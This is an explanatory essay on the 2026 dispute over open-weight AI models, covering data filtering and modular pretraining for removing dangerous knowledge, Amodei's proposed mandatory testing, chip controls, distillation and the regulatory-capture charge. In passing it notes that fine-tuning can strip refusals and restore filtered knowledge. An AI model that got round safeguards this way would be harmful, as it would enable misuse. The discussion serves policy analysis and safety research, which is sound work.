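Filtering has limits too. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined supplying information this way with fine-tuning. The researchers measured knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. Their models were also tiny by 2026 standards, as Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights.

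Filtering also forces a developer to choose between a model with knowledge of virology and one without it, or to pay for training both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), which Amodei cites in his 2026 post, describes a method meant to avoid this choice. AE Studio, a research company, developed it with Anthropic. The method adds a small group of extra neurons to each layer of a model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but the resulting updates are made mainly or entirely to the virology group. Deleting that group afterwards removes most of what the model learned from the virology text.

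The team tested this on models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised type of code. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by fine-tuning in both cases. Trying to erase knowledge after training worked much less well, because fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. One training run with four groups gives sixteen versions of the model. A developer could in principle publish the weights without the virology group and offer the complete model to approved laboratories as a hosted service.

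That is still some way off. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights. Removal was more effective in larger models when each was compared with an unrestricted model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to have lost.

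Results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and some developers filter out sequences from dangerous viruses. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge may persist inside such models and that common techniques can recover it. The filtered sequences are often public, so a determined user can also train the model on them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that in practice filtering slows or deters determined users but does not stop them.

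Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to remove. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities could be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Most customers of a coding assistant wouldn't miss its knowledge of virology, but finding a security flaw takes much the same understanding of software as fixing one. The modular method did isolate cybersecurity text, but the team tested how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could still break into a network.

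## What rules does Amodei want, and would they amount to a ban?

Amodei wants governments to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, and to have the power to block any that are too dangerous. He does not want to ban open-weight models as a category, and his rules would not affect most of them. But if a developer could not remove a model's dangerous abilities, an open-weight version would probably fail the test, and the result for that model would be the same as a ban.

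### The July 2026 dispute

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again trying to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped those plans, but some of them had since left.

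An outright ban was only one possibility, and one of Axios' sources expected pressure through procurement rules and the threat of listing. Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce on weights that anyone can download.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, blamed the leading closed laboratories, which he said "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Axios did not name the source or the laboratories, so this is weak evidence against Anthropic in particular.

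On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibiting them. They argued that defenders need models about as strong as the advanced AI attackers will use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and asked that open models not face "premature restrictions".

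Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed the letter and would gain most from a crackdown. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. Counts of signatories differ because the list kept growing. PPC Land gives 77, including OpenAI and Google. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's page for the letter gave more than 270 a day later.

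Amodei published his post on Monday 27 July. He agreed with much of the letter and denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban, but he did not sign.

### Why he thinks a ban would miss the danger

In his post for Anthropic, Amodei considers whether a ban on use by American businesses would address his two main fears. The first is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. A rule about what American companies may download would not affect such a model.

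His second fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. He thinks open weights can make this more likely, whichever country the model comes from. But the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would target the wrong people.

The argument is sound for those two fears, but some officials have others. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that China distributes them to make other countries dependent, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave. A ban on business use would reduce dependence and keep hidden flaws out of American systems. Amodei does not weigh either benefit in his post. Even so, the committee first recommends building an American alternative and finding out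 which models companies are running.

### Chip controls and action against distillation

Amodei's main answer to the first fear is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. His argument relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he argues that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. The controls would also slow the training of models outside American jurisdiction, which would help a little to limit misuse.

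Distillation weakens these controls because it saves so much computing power. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Kimi K3 was roughly that far behind, which fits his account but would also fit a simpler explanation, that the controls do not work very well. It is impossible to tell from the size of the gap which is right.

Anthropic bans accounts that it catches distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to PPC Land, the company concedes that it often identifies them only after they have collected a lot of material, and that the operators use many fake accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history in October 2026, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. Amodei also wants government action, because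 no company can solve the problem alone.

The letter's signatories also accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, so the two sides disagree less on this than the public argument suggests. The signatories worry more that a badly written rule would cover ordinary distillation. Other critics told Axios that Anthropic is an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement is a fair reason to question Anthropic's standing, but it has no bearing on whether distillation undermines chip controls.

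Neither measure singles out open weights, but both would reduce the supply of good open-weight models, because many of the best ones are Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### How mandatory testing would work

Testing is the measure that could directly block an open-weight release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei calls for technical testing of frontier models, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. He wants the government to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Amodei's essay, could not block a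 release.

The details are in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), which came out with the essay. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer tests its model for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It publishes a summary of the results.
2. An independent evaluator, with access to the developer's strongest models and its unredacted risk report, publishes a second opinion.
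3. A government agency checks that both did their work properly, and whether either found that the models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their active safeguards.
4. If so, the agency can seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models. In extreme cases it can restrict models already in use.

Under the framework, the power to block is one of several options, and governments could start with something lighter. Amodei asks for that power outright in his essay, with protection against political favouritism. That protection matters because, when Anthropic and the White House disagreed in the summer of 2026 about how serious a security flaw was, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's two strongest models offline for nearly three weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, observes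 that Anthropic then made the same argument found in the letter it later declined to sign.

The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds would exempt universities and nearly all start-ups. They would also exempt a company with little revenue that trained a dangerous model on a $600 million research budget. That exemption is inconsistent with Amodei's later demand that "all sufficiently capable models" go through testing. The framework suggests adding a threshold based on capability as training gets cheaper.

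He has since asked for more. In September 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors, according to *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026). A second part followed on 30 November with five principles for legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton thinks the prospects for legislation could improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

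### Would two equally dangerous models get the same result?

Suppose two companies have built models that are equally good at breaking into computer networks, and have trained them to refuse criminal requests. One company will host its model, and the other will publish the weights.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | The same | The same |
| Refusals | The host can repair them | Users can remove them by fine-tuning |
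| Monitoring and bans | The host does both | Only if whoever runs the model chooses to |
| Order to restrict the model after release | The host can obey | Existing copies stay in use |
| Likely result | Pass | Fail |

Anthropic's framework has no clause on open weights and would hold equally capable models to the same standards. But because it judges risk with safeguards in place, those standards give different results for open-weight and hosted models. The regulator's power to restrict a model after release makes the difference larger. A regulator may accept some uncertainty about a hosted model because it can restrict that model later, but it can effectively restrict an open-weight model only before release.

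For the second company, this is a ban on releasing that model openly. The ban isn't necessarily unfair, since the open-weight model is easier to misuse. It would be unfair if evaluators accepted the host's description of its safeguards without testing them. A neutral test has to include serious attempts to jailbreak the hosted model and steal its weights. Anthropic's proposal includes penetration testing and security rules, but its fairness would depend on how hard the evaluators tried to break the safeguards.

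Amodei gives two answers to this problem. The first is the exemption for less capable models, which covers most of what people download today. But that exemption may shrink. If the government sets a fixed limit on cyber ability, closed models will reach it first, and the best open-weight models will reach it perhaps six or seven months later, based on the latest estimate of the gap. From then on, every leading open-weight model would be over the limit. The second answer is that the limit need not stay fixed. If companies use those months to repair their software, the same ability becomes less dangerous, and evaluators could approve a release they would have refused earlier, so the rule would delay open models instead of banning them.

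His other answer is that the results should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". This is partly true, because tests could show that a model lacks the dangerous ability, or that its developer has removed it in a way that survives fine-tuning, as the research on modular training attempts to do. But in the same post he says that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and that release is irreversible, so part of the result is already known. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a model's potential for misuse depends on the safeguards "its developers put in place" and on how they test them. With open weights, it also depends on whether users remove those safeguards.

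Zvi Mowshowitz headed a section of *AI #179 Part 2* "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". If he is right, every open-weight frontier model would fail an accurate safety test, and Amodei's neutral rule would amount to a ban on them.

### What can American testing do about a Chinese model?

American testers can examine a Chinese model but cannot stop or delay its release. The British and American institutes published their joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, as Axios noted in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That gave them four days to warn people before the date on which Moonshot had promised to release the weights.

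The Trump administration has not tried to get that power. Axios reported in early August that the administration's testing framework was voluntary, covered closed models, and explicitly placed no restrictions on open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that such a framework was never suited to Chinese models like Kimi K3. The government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List either as of mid-October, according to Zhou.

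Congress could go further. A July 2026 bill, *The Frontier Act*, defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification and copying, which would cover publishing weights. But if a Chinese model failed an American test, the government could enforce the result only inside the United States, by stopping American companies from hosting or using the model. Amodei says that stopping American companies from using such models does nothing about bad actors. Stopping them from hosting the model would help a little more, since few people can run a model as large as K3 themselves, but an attacker could rent it from a host abroad.

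A test that applied only in the United States would also put American open-weight developers at a disadvantage. If one of their models failed, they would have to host it instead of releasing its weights, while a Chinese competitor could release the weights of an equally capable model.

Amodei accepts that testing "would need to be global" and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Sacks is sure that China will not adopt the same constraints. A little evidence suggests that China might hold models back for its own reasons. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. But that would be a trade measure, and would not let anyone test a model for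 safety and block it. Until there is an agreement, testing would restrict American models much more than the Chinese ones that started the dispute.

### Is this regulatory capture?

Many of Amodei's critics think his safety proposals are meant to protect Anthropic from competition. Nvidia made that charge in 2025, saying that lobbying for regulatory capture against open source would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Noqta (2026) reports that in June 2026 his 2023 Senate testimony about a "very dangerous path" spread on X in more than 5,000 posts, and critics called the safety argument a competitive moat. *The real AI doomsday scenario?*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, predicts that Amodei would send open-source models to "software jail" and calls open source key to winning the technology race.

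Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, which signed the letter, has a different complaint. In July he called the AI industry "effing insane" (Moore, 2026, *‘Something has gone completely wrong’*). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the risks of AI while selling their most powerful models to companies and governments. The day before, Palantir had warned in a manifesto that an organisation that lets others control its model weights gives up control of its own future (赵, *狂喷大模型巨头！Palantir CEO*). Karp later argued that the laboratories call for regulation to escape legal responsibility, according to Wallstreetcn's *Palantir CEO猛批Anthropic CEO*.

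Sacks predicts "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. He expects models to wait for approval while China moves ahead. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, but he concedes that large chains probably find it easier to comply.

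Amodei answered the charge on X in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He cited California's SB 53, an AI transparency law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wants stricter tests at the frontier than behind it, which he says would help challengers, "including open-weights".

This answer works well for start-ups, the usual victims of regulatory capture, but less well for the companies that most threaten Anthropic. A free model takes business from Claude when it is nearly as good, and by then its developer is likely to be large enough, and the model capable enough, to need testing. So the rules could protect Anthropic from its strongest open-weight competitors even if Amodei sincerely wants them for safety. They would also impose costs on Anthropic, which a company interested only in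 its market share might not choose. His critics have commercial interests as well. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run open models, and Amodei wants to close off part of Nvidia's market in China.

### Would open weights spread power?

In Sacks's account of the disagreement, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

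Amodei calls the choice between regulation and wide distribution a false one. In his August post, he argues that AI tends to concentrate power under any rules because the best models need enormous computing power. He therefore expects only limited help from open weights, including the weights on a flash drive that he discussed with ChinaTalk. He thinks fair institutions protect people better, and compares them to courts, which can seem elitist but defend the vulnerable better than mob justice does.

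Amodei is probably right that open weights would not make power equal, but they separate ownership of the model from ownership of the chips. A customer refused by one host can go to another, even if every host is a large company. The government could take Claude Fable 5 away from all its users by pressuring one company, but it could not have done that to a model with copies on thousands of servers.

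Amodei would instead limit both companies and governments by law. In the June essay he proposes, for example, that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. That could protect people where courts are independent, but it would not help people who already live under an autocracy.

On the day the September essay appeared, the engineer Jake Gold asked Amodei to support the opposite kind of law, one requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. He believes it would slow the frontier companies down and do real harm to Anthropic. The law would break up private control of the models people use, but companies could still keep their strongest models for themselves. It would also stop companies from offering a dangerous model to the public only through a monitored service, which Amodei's testing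 rules would allow.
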